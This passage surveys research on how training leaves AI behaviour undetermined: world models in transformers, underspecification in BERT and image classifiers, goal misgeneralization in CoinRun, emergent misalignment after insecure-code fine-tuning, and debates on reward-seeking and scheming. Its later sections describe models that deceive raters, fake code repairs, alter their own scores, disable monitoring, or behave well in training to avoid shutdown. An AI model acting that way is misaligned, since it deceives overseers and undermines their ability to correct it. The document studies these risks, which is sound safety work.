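*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) re-examined the taxi model trained on random routes and found an accurate map in its internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They also edited the activity to "move" the taxi next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model then made the correct final turn at least once, so it was using the map. A separate part of the activity acted as a compass pointing towards the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal turns but had trouble reaching distant destinations.

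The failures occurred because the model lost track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can override it, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. The signal weakens sharply when a ride is already long but still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the total in normal conditions and 5.4% in the test used to reconstruct the map. The model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides in that test and on 25.6% of rides with forced detours. Strengthening the signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

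This also changes how we should interpret the test with two routes to the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 such pairs, 94 of which the model had failed. In every pair, the model's activity gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The errors came later, on difficult continuations. However, the detailed analysis covers only the model trained on random routes, so it doesn't show that the models trained on shortest routes contain an equally good map.

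The training objective can matter as well as the routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared four objectives on taxi data. The transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state produced the most consistent map, scoring 0.71 on a version of the two-route test, where a perfect map would score 1. Given what Beckmann and colleagues found, part of this improvement may come from handling unusual routes better rather than from a better map.

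### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper by Vafa and others, reports a similar experiment with planets. A transformer trained on orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately. The team then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new data. If the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics, its predictions of force should have followed the law of gravitation, but the formula that best fitted them was nonsensical.

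In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigate why. Kepler described the shapes of orbits, and Newton later explained them by a force. The transformer had apparently learned something closer to Kepler's description, even with 20 billion tokens (units of training data). *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a Newtonian model emerges only if the designers build in specific biases. It also argues that adapting a model to test it can corrupt the physics the model has learned, so a poor result might partly reflect the test.

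### Why the theorems and the tests can both be right

A counterexample to the theorems would be an agent that has low regret on a rich set of tasks but whose choices do not determine a model of its environment. Neither the taxi model nor the orbit model is such an agent.

The taxi model was trained to predict the next turn, and its high score on single turns does not imply low regret on whole journeys. If 99.9% of turns are legal and errors are independent, about 10% of 100-turn rides will contain an illegal turn. The model did much worse when it was forced to take detours. The theorems also do not imply that an agent with high regret lacks a world model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn one and still fail because it plans badly. Similarly, the taxi model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position.

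The orbit model did well, but on a narrow task. Kepler's description and Newton's law give nearly the same predictions for planets on undisturbed orbits, so a model can score well in training without learning the force law. The theorem about goals with many steps would not rule this out, because it guarantees that an agent knows what follows what, not that it knows the mechanism. Training could distinguish the two accounts only if it included changes such as doubling the sun's mass or sending another star past the planets. Richens and Everitt require changes of this kind, and an agent could not predict their effects accurately by relying on the shapes of familiar orbits.

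The theorems are hard to use as proof that a real system has a good world model, because nobody can check its regret on every goal or under every change. They are easier to use for finding failures. If a system's choices do not reflect some fact about its environment, and the tasks are rich enough to depend on that fact, the system must do badly on at least one of them. An evaluator who suspects such a gap can look for that task, much as Vafa and colleagues did with detours.

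## What does training leave open outside the training data?

The theorems about capable agents concern what an agent must know to reach the goals it is given. They leave open which goal a system will pursue if training only rewarded it for success. If two goals lead to the same actions everywhere in training, they get the same score, however much skill the tasks demand. Training can therefore determine what a system is able to do without determining how it will use that ability outside the training data.

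We therefore have to judge richness one respect at a time. Take two solutions, and call an input *distinguishing* if their losses on it differ. Then

gap in training loss = share of distinguishing inputs × average gap on those inputs

A driving simulator with ten thousand different roads is rich overall, but the red light may still always be at the top of the traffic signal. If so, a system that responds to the light's colour gets the same score as one that responds to its position. Adding a few signals mounted sideways would separate the two systems, but adding another ten thousand roads with the same upright signals would not.

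### Equal scores, different grammar

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many systems that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. These systems can still behave very differently on data from other sources.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the questions on average.

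A simple shortcut works on much of the training data, which is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. McCoy and colleagues also tested the copies on sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

| First sentence | Second sentence (not implied) | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
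| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most copies relied heavily on the shortcut. The degree of reliance varied with the seed in the first two rows but hardly at all in the third, where every copy failed. The same training therefore left one point of grammar to chance but led all the copies to make the same error on another.

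*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Juneja and others, who found that the copies that did well and the copies that did badly also lie in separate basins of the loss. The solution set for this task therefore has at least two distinct regions in weight space, and small random differences early in fine-tuning can determine which one a copy ends up in.

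### Does more data remove the ambiguity?

D'Amour and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which had first learned from a collection of about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

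| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The extra data and size made the network much more accurate on every test. They also reduced the spread on pixelated images, but the spread on low-contrast images grew. Part of that growth may be because ResNet-50 did so poorly on those images that its copies had little room to differ. But all 30 copies of BiT shared one pretraining run, so the experiment probably understates how much separately pretrained copies would vary. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to accuracy on distorted ones, so choosing the copy that did best on the standard test would not reliably give the most robust one.

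The same problem occurred in medicine. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease performed about equally well on images from cameras used in training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera not used in training, and two of them also differed in how reliable their predicted probabilities were.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which using the wrong feature improves a model's score. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, so a classifier trained on their photographs scores better if it uses the ink. That fault should appear with every seed, whereas an underspecified procedure can produce different faults with different seeds.

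Newer language models are fairly consistent from seed to seed on what training tests most often. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that language modelling was largely stable across fifty pretraining runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assigned to each next word. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as we would expect if the data determine only what they test often.

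Safety behaviour after fine-tuning is less settled. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made every model in the experiment more harmful, but the size of the increase depended on the random seed. In the most variable case, five copies of a Llama model with about a billion weights had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 after the same training with different seeds.

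None of these experiments compared optimisers. McCoy and colleagues suggest two remedies, a stronger inductive bias and training data that cover more kinds of sentence, but they tested neither.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the BERT experiment the copies disagreed, which at least showed that something was undetermined. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where the runs learned the same wrong goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generated 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

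The team then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but whatever the seed, they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the environment did not determine which one the agents learned. An inductive bias must have done so, probably because "go right" is easier to learn.

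In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "goal" only to describe behaviour, and does not assume that the system represents a goal internally.

Variety in training helped to make the failure possible, because the agent needs varied obstacles to become skilful enough to pursue the wrong goal competently. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent trained on too few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves, which fail as soon as the level changes. Competence can also make the result worse than random behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order,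 the agent kept following even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving, and it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

CoinRun also shows that one agent can contain two different wrong goals. The agents had two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor took the agent straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall. Training had rewarded neither reaching the wall nor going right as such, and until then the two goals had never required different moves.

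### How many levels does it take?

Langosco and colleagues next trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The variety in the other 98,000 levels had not had this effect. An agent that ignored the coin in the 2,000 levels would have lost at most 2% of its reward.

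The amount of difference matters as well as the number of levels. In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. Langosco and colleagues let the position of the cheese vary within a small region around that corner, then enlarged the region step by step. The mouse continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. The cheese was now often outside the corner, but heading for the corner was still a good way to get close to it, so the mouse lost little by pursuing the wrong goal.

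Shah and colleagues give a similar example. An agent in a small grid world earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. Shields protect it but earn nothing. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In these longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training data showed that shields earn nothing, but this rarely mattered within 25 steps. An agent trained on 100-step episodes met enough situations without monsters to behave correctly.

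In some cases it isn't even clear what the right goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape had earned the same reward in training, so only the designers could say whether choosing the gem was a mistake.

Later remedies are meant to make better use of a few distinguishing levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes methods that choose training levels by estimated regret instead of at random. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1% of its reward under random selection. But its regret on those levels is high, so the new methods select them more often. If they came to make up 30% of training, the same agent could lose up to 30%. In a game where the cheese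 is usually in the corner, all these methods produced the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while random selection did not. Some still worked with fewer. The methods depend on a good estimate of regret, and in one game, one way of estimating it failed to pick out the distinguishing levels. They also cannot select kinds of levels that the designers' program never generates.

An older approach requires access to new situations but not to the correct answers in them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent named ACE learned to pursue the coin after it continued learning in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any information about reward there.

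All these remedies changed the data. In these experiments, varying the position of the coin or the cheese removed the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues mention a different inductive bias as an alternative.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In a more surprising case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with replies that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes praising dictators, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the study's rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

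The fine-tuning data fit both a narrow solution, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly in general". No example distinguishes the two, because the data contain no questions on subjects other than code. One would naturally have expected the narrow solution, since the model had previously learned to behave well on those subjects.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with many kinds of data:

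| Further training | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice in any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance | Broad misalignment |
| Correct advice in the same subjects | No broad misalignment |
| Rewards for wrong answers, with no examples to copy | Broad misalignment |
| Rewards that a model could earn by cheating on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
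| Insecure code, followed by 200 harmless examples | Misalignment gone |

Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in models that never had safety training, so losing that training does not fully explain it.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also finds the effect in openly available models. On questions outside the training subject, 27% of answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 35% after bad financial advice and 27% after bad sports advice. But rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

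### Why is the broad solution easier to learn?

A model that gives bad advice only about money has to learn both the bad advice and the condition that limits it. Nothing in the data rewards learning the condition. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Soligo and others, which found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, according to measures of efficiency and stability. Similarly, in modular addition, training favoured the more efficient of two competing circuits that both fitted the data.

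The broad solution may be easy to learn because most of it already exists in the model. Wang and colleagues point to their experiments in which rewarding wrong answers was enough to produce broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and conveys far less than a written example. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and found several features that correspond to misaligned characters. One, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

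Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, pretraining gives a model a way to represent a malicious speaker, and a narrow set of bad examples is enough to activate it.

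Nadaf tested whether the representation exists before fine-tuning. A model read the same replies twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in its activity gave a small set of directions, and the directions for four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than expected by chance. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions instead had no effect. Adding the original directions to a model without the bad training raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

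Removing the directions did not make training find the narrow solution, though, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained to give. The study covers one model with 14 billion weights, and some of its results make the findings harder to interpret. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, insecure code presented as educational produced at least as many misaligned answers as insecure code without that framing, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found. The first training step on harmless chat also pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did.

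### More variety of the wrong kind

In CoinRun a small amount of variety removed the ambiguity, but Nadaf found that one kind of variety makes emergent misalignment worse. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than keeping it in one, and more than combining four separately trained models would explain. The data covered more subjects but still included no examples of good behaviour to contrast with the bad. They also made the narrow solution more complicated, since a model would have to learn four exceptions instead of one. A longer list of exceptions makes a single general rule simpler by comparison, much as extra examples favoured the general rule over memorising in modular addition.

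Changing the size of the training steps did not help either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several step-size schedules. Some shrank the steps gradually, while others raised and lowered them in cycles, which might have moved the model to a different low-loss region. No run behaved clearly better at an equal or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, models with a lower loss on the narrow data were more misaligned, so a more effective optimiser would probably have increased misalignment. They tested the schedules on only one model and dataset, and did not try a different kind of optimiser.

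Data that distinguish the two solutions do seem to help. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment with 200 harmless examples, and some of the harmless data that worked had nothing to do with safety. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such results. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to correct the models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples had replies of different lengths. Once the researchers had made the lengths similar, they could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly. If length is a good enough clue to which replies are bad, a model may learn to behave well only when its replies have a certain length, and the training data don't distinguish this from behaving well in general.

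*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, from November 2026, still calls the reason for the broad generalisation contested, and *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence for a stable internal sign of the effect. Zhang and colleagues found that even highly rated human answers about chemistry caused some broad misalignment, though the worst-rated answers caused more. This result fits poorly with the idea that the model has simply inferred a malicious author. The experiments by Wang, Nadaf and Zhang and their colleagues used models released in 2024 or early 2025, so they don't show how strong the effect is in the newest models.

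### Who knows which variety is missing?

Developers could add the missing variety in all three cases, often with little work. Moving the coin in 2% of levels and adding 200 harmless examples were both minor changes. A developer who knew that a language model was ignoring word order could write more sentences like "The lawyer visited the doctor" for the training data.

But the developer has to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training and confirm that it works in CoinRun, but they say a core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant diversity. Training data have many features that never change, and nobody notices most of them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life. If the user always met friends in restaurants, the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what the user prefers" would have earned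 the same reward. Before 2020, few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in training.

Researchers can look for undetermined behaviour in several ways without a list of what to vary. Shah and colleagues suggest training many copies of a system and deferring to a person whenever the copies disagree. This would have caught many of the BERT copies' mistakes on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. But it would have missed the errors on passive sentences, which nearly every copy got wrong, and the failure of the CoinRun agents, which all ran to the right. Training a second system with a penalty for resembling the first, as in the experiments on memory networks, could reveal more alternatives, but someone would still have to choose the inputs to compare them on.

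The hardest case is a system whose behaviour depends on whether it is in training. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that pursues a goal its designers did not intend, but behaves well in training because it knows they would otherwise shut it down. It scores the same in training as a model with the intended goal. The designers know exactly what the training data lacks, which is situations outside training, but they may be unable to add them, because such a model would behave well in any situation it recognised as training.

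Shah and colleagues therefore also propose examining what happens inside the model. The "toxic persona" feature gives this idea some support, since it sometimes revealed that a model was becoming misaligned before the model's sampled answers did. But Wang and colleagues found the feature by comparing normal models with models they already knew were misaligned.

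## Can we predict a system by asking what its training rewards most?

Nobody can examine a system or compare copies of it before it is trained, but a forecaster can still ask which behaviour the training would reward most and predict that one. Because people have blind spots, a capable enough system that learns from human ratings could sometimes get more reward by misleading its raters than by being honest.

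Ajeya Cotra (2022), in the *Appendices* to an essay on how AI might take over, defends this way of forecasting. Cotra imagines a powerful model that learns a wide range of tasks from human feedback and automated scores. Cotra predicts that the model will *play the training game*, meaning it will behave well where good behaviour scores best, and otherwise do whatever scores higher and escapes notice.

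### Who has to prove what?

Some researchers expect such a model to stay honest even where dishonesty would earn more. Cotra replies that they are in effect claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent regularly falls short. The optimum is a single target and there are countless ways to miss it, so the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts a specific miss. Cotra describes a kind of experiment that would help to meet it:

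1. Show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red.
2. Choose a reward that should encourage the model to use this ability, such as a point for each red object it approaches.
3. Predict that the model will do some other specific thing instead, such as approach purple objects because gradient descent finds that more natural.
4. Run the training and show that the prediction was right.

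Cotra wants a large number of successes, in different domains, and expects most people to agree that they would be hard to produce. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin don't qualify, because running to the right had not reduced their reward in training. In 2022 Cotra also thought that models knew too little about their own situation for simple experiments to be informative, and compared such experiments to aliens studying mice to find out whether an approaching human spaceship is dangerous. This objection is weaker now that some models reason explicitly about how people grade them.

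The most likely result of training can still be improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has a 20% chance of reaching the best-scoring behaviour, and that the other 80% is split evenly among 1,000 suboptimal behaviours, at 0.08% each. The best-scoring behaviour is then the best single guess, but that guess is probably wrong. If 700 of the 1,000 alternatives include a refusal to lie for a small gain, there is a 56% chance that the system will refuse. Someone who predicts honesty therefore doesn't have to know which suboptimal behaviour training will produce, but they do need evidence that the likely ones are mostly honest. Cotra's challenge applies to that claim too.

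How much reward a model loses by being honest also matters. If a lie would fool the raters in 1% of tasks and gain 0.3 points each time, an honest model loses an average of 0.003 points per task. Cotra accepts that training might produce an honest model if honesty earned almost as much reward as lying, perhaps because lying is more complicated, but expects the difference in reward to be significant. Even a small difference can be enough, since moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels changed what most agents learned.

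### Does variety remove the incentive?

Some researchers hope that varied data will help with human raters as it did with the coin. If a model gets feedback from people with different knowledge, politics and biases, their errors might cancel out, leaving honesty as the only behaviour that is always rewarded.

Cotra doubts it. A model may well behave better if it can't tell who will rate it or whether a situation is a trap. But it would still know that people are training it, and variety would only change which strategy scores best. The model could look for clues about the rater and whether the episode is a trick. Flattery works on almost everyone, and some kinds of cheating would take longer to uncover than anyone is likely to spend investigating.

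Variety could even make matters worse. In a narrow environment, engineers could perhaps ensure that being helpful, honest and harmless always earns the most reward, and the model could follow that as a simple rule. In an environment full of odd cases, simple rules fail more often, so training favours a model that works out how to get the most reward in each case. Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied environments favour search supports this, but a few rules may still cover most cases, which would weaken both arguments.

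Penalties have a similar limit. Suppose the trainers stage opportunities to cheat and punish the model for taking them. The best strategy is then to avoid any opportunity they might have staged. If the model later discovers a software flaw that no human knows about, it can infer that nobody planted it, so this strategy doesn't rule out exploiting it. If the trainers also retroactively lower the reward for cheating they discover later, the best strategy is to avoid any cheating they might ever discover.

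All of this concerns which behaviour scores best. Cotra mostly relies on the burden of proof to address the separate question of whether training finds that behaviour.

### Reward as a source of habits

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 to the assumption that a system trained with reward will come to want reward. In the kind of reinforcement learning he discussed, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is then processing the rubbish, the bin and the position of its arm. Training strengthens those computations, and the robot acquires a habit of clearing up rubbish. It may later learn that someone delivers the reward by pressing a button. But no computation about the button has ever led to a reward, so the robot has no habit of trying to press it. It might even avoid the button,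 since pressing it would change its habits and leave rubbish on the floor.

Turner also rejects the inference from "training selects for X" to "the system pursues X". Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people use contraception. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it, such as running to the right in the original CoinRun levels.

This does not fully answer Cotra, whose argument is about cases where the intended behaviour gets less reward, such as when raters prefer a convincing lie to a true answer. However, reward can strengthen only behaviour that occurs, so a model that never tries such a lie will not be trained to tell it. Cotra expects a capable model to try something like this at some point, and the reward would then make it more likely to do so again. Which of them is right about a given system depends partly on how widely it explores during training.

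Turner has since revised part of the argument, having first assumed that a system learns what reward is only after it has formed other goals. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they can reason about it from the start of that training, and the training can strengthen that reasoning. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't make reward a system's main goal.

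Turner proposes a strict test. The system must reliably choose more reward over completing the task when it can't have both, and it must try to influence the reward signal itself. Passing a programming test by writing in the expected answers wouldn't count. In an experiment Turner cites, Anthropic's model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The choice of algorithm may also matter. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern, who argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward.

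### Are there predictable shortfalls?

Researchers know of some regular biases in training. Varma and colleagues used one of them, weight decay, to predict ungrokking, in which a network goes back to memorising when it trains on fewer examples. This was a specific and surprising prediction about gradient descent, but it falls short of what Cotra asked for because the memorising and generalising solutions both fitted the data.

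Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point to a bias towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. They think this bias makes *scheming* unlikely. A scheming model hides its real aims and behaves well until it can safely act on them, so it has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that nobody can stop it.

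This is the right kind of prediction because it names a direction in which training should fall short, but it doesn't give the size of the effect. Networks learn sharp distinctions when the reward is large enough, as image classifiers do when they separate huskies from wolves. To use the bias in a forecast, we would have to know how much reward it can outweigh.

### Three motives with the same record

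In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model*, which organises these possibilities by cause and effect. Its basic unit is a *cognitive pattern*, a part of a system's processing that drives its actions. When those actions have consequences that lead to a high score, such as passing a test, training strengthens the pattern, which then influences what the system does in deployment, when people put it to use. The central question is which patterns do most, through their actions in training, to cause their own survival.

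Three kinds of pattern could do well:

- A **reward-seeker** aims at the high score itself, or at something close to it.
- A **schemer** has some distant goal, and aims to survive training so that it can serve that goal later.
- A **patchwork** of drives aims at various things that tended to produce high scores, such as passing the visible tests or agreeing with the user.

Imagine a programming assistant whose training tests sometimes give a faked repair a better score than a real one:

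| Situation | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a real repair scores best | Repairs the program | Repairs the program | Repairs the program |
| Training: a fake scores best | Fakes it | Fakes it | Fakes it |
| In use: nothing scores the work | Hard to predict, as there is no score to aim at | Probably repairs it, to keep people's trust | Follows whichever habit the request triggers |
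| In use: a chance to alter its own scores | Takes it | Takes it only if that helps its goal | Probably ignores it |
| In use: a chance to disable its monitoring for good | Takes it if that would raise its score | Takes it if it is likely to succeed | Probably ignores it |

The first two rows would be the same in any training log, so catching the assistant faking a repair in training doesn't reveal its motive. The motive matters more as systems become more capable, because a reward-seeker or a schemer could invent new ways of getting what it wants, while a patchwork tuned to its training tasks probably wouldn't carry out a plan unlike any of those tasks.

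If patterns earn equal reward, selection doesn't change their relative strength, which depends on where they began. As a crude illustration, suppose the patchwork starts with 90% of the influence on the system's actions, the reward-seeker with 9% and the schemer with 1%, and each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by the reward it earns. With equal rewards, these shares never change. If the patchwork earns 1% less than the others because it misses some opportunities, then after 500 rounds its share is about 6%, the reward-seeker's is about 85% and the schemer's is about 9%. Training has nearly eliminated the patchwork, but the ratio between the other two is still nine to one. That ratio can't be predicted from reward alone, because it comes from the system's earlier training and inductive biases.

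According to a 2026 clarification, the model leaves out some important causes. A system may reflect on its aims and change them, and this could matter more than selection. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than natural selection. Once AI systems have better memories and exchange more information with one another, they too might acquire new aims during use. If so, predictions based on training will become less reliable the longer a system runs.

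### Does reality correct skills but not values?

Eliezer Yudkowsky also denies that training on an objective produces a system that pursues exactly that objective, but draws a pessimistic conclusion. *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) argues that training corrects beliefs but not goals. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which raise the loss, so gradient descent corrects the beliefs. There is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, so training pushes very different systems towards it. But an unwanted goal doesn't raise the loss as long as the system acts well in every training case. Yudkowsky therefore expects skills to carry over to new situations further than good values do. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but people have used them to reach the Moon, and they care about many things besides having children.

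The theorems about capable agents make part of this precise, because they establish what an agent must know but not what it will want.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, adds that models keep correcting their skills after training. Suppose faulty data have taught a model that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with a 2. When the model uses a logarithm to design a bridge, its calculations will conflict, and it will look for the mistake because its goal is a working design. Suppose instead that flawed ratings have taught a model to be kind but also to make people dependent on it. If it notices this second goal, no failed calculation will mark the goal as a mistake, so whether it tries to change depends on what it already values.

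Skills are also easier than values for trainers to get right. Engineers who meant to train a model on weather records but loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake would still get a more knowledgeable model. A comparable mistake in the data meant to teach values could teach the wrong values.

Without outside correction, good values would be as stable after training as bad ones, so the asymmetry is a danger only if training gets the values wrong to begin with. The Goodfire essay argues that it usually will, because a model that really cared about people would pass up some rewards, for instance by being sincere where raters prefer agreement. This returns to Cotra's question of how much reward a model loses by being honest.

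Beren Millidge (2024) argues for the opposite asymmetry in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Small children know what they want long before they can get it. The reward models that developers use to score a language model's answers are often a small addition to a large network, and they work fairly well. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from text, because people write about them constantly. And a judge that is uncertain can assume the worst, whereas an agent that has to act can't avoid uncertainty so easily.

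These points are good evidence that models will understand what people value. Yudkowsky's argument is about whether models will act on those values, and a reward-seeker needs to understand its raters' values at least as well as an honest model does. Millidge accepts that researchers do not fully understand how to instil values in a system that learns by reinforcement, and that a system optimising hard against a reward model may find the reward model's errors. Still, a reliable judge would help developers, who could use it to find and correct bad behaviour that human raters miss.

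### Do many bad solutions make a bad one likely?

The researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument for expecting scheming. A model that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals, while almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to behave well in training. There are therefore "more" schemers that get high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

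Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of the counting argument. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions fail on other problems, so counting alone would wrongly predict that the network would fail too. Training can find such bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded failure on new data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on other data, and their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

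Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't assume all solutions are equally likely, and they put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also doubt that a network has a separate goal slot that training could fill with almost any goal. They see a goal as a description of a system's behaviour, so they think we should predict it from the behaviour in the training data.

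Several readers replied that a counting argument doesn't have to treat every function alike. If we count settings of the weights instead, simple functions get more of the total because more settings produce them, and the argument then correctly predicts that networks generalise. One standard way to express this gives a solution that takes k bits to describe a weight of 2^−k. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits and has 1,000 unwanted rivals:

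| Length of each rival's description | Combined share of the rivals |
|---|---|
| 25 bits | 97% |
| 30 bits | 49% |
| 35 bits | 3% |

The number of rivals is the same in every row, so the result depends on how much more complicated the rivals are than the intended goal, which the two sides dispute. One reader argued that the simplest goals would be nothing like what people want, and that a schemer could have any of them. Another pointed out that countless strange goals also fit the CoinRun levels with a moved coin, yet most agents learned to seek the coin. A schemer also has to keep track of both what is true and what it is pretending, and the extra running time may count against it.

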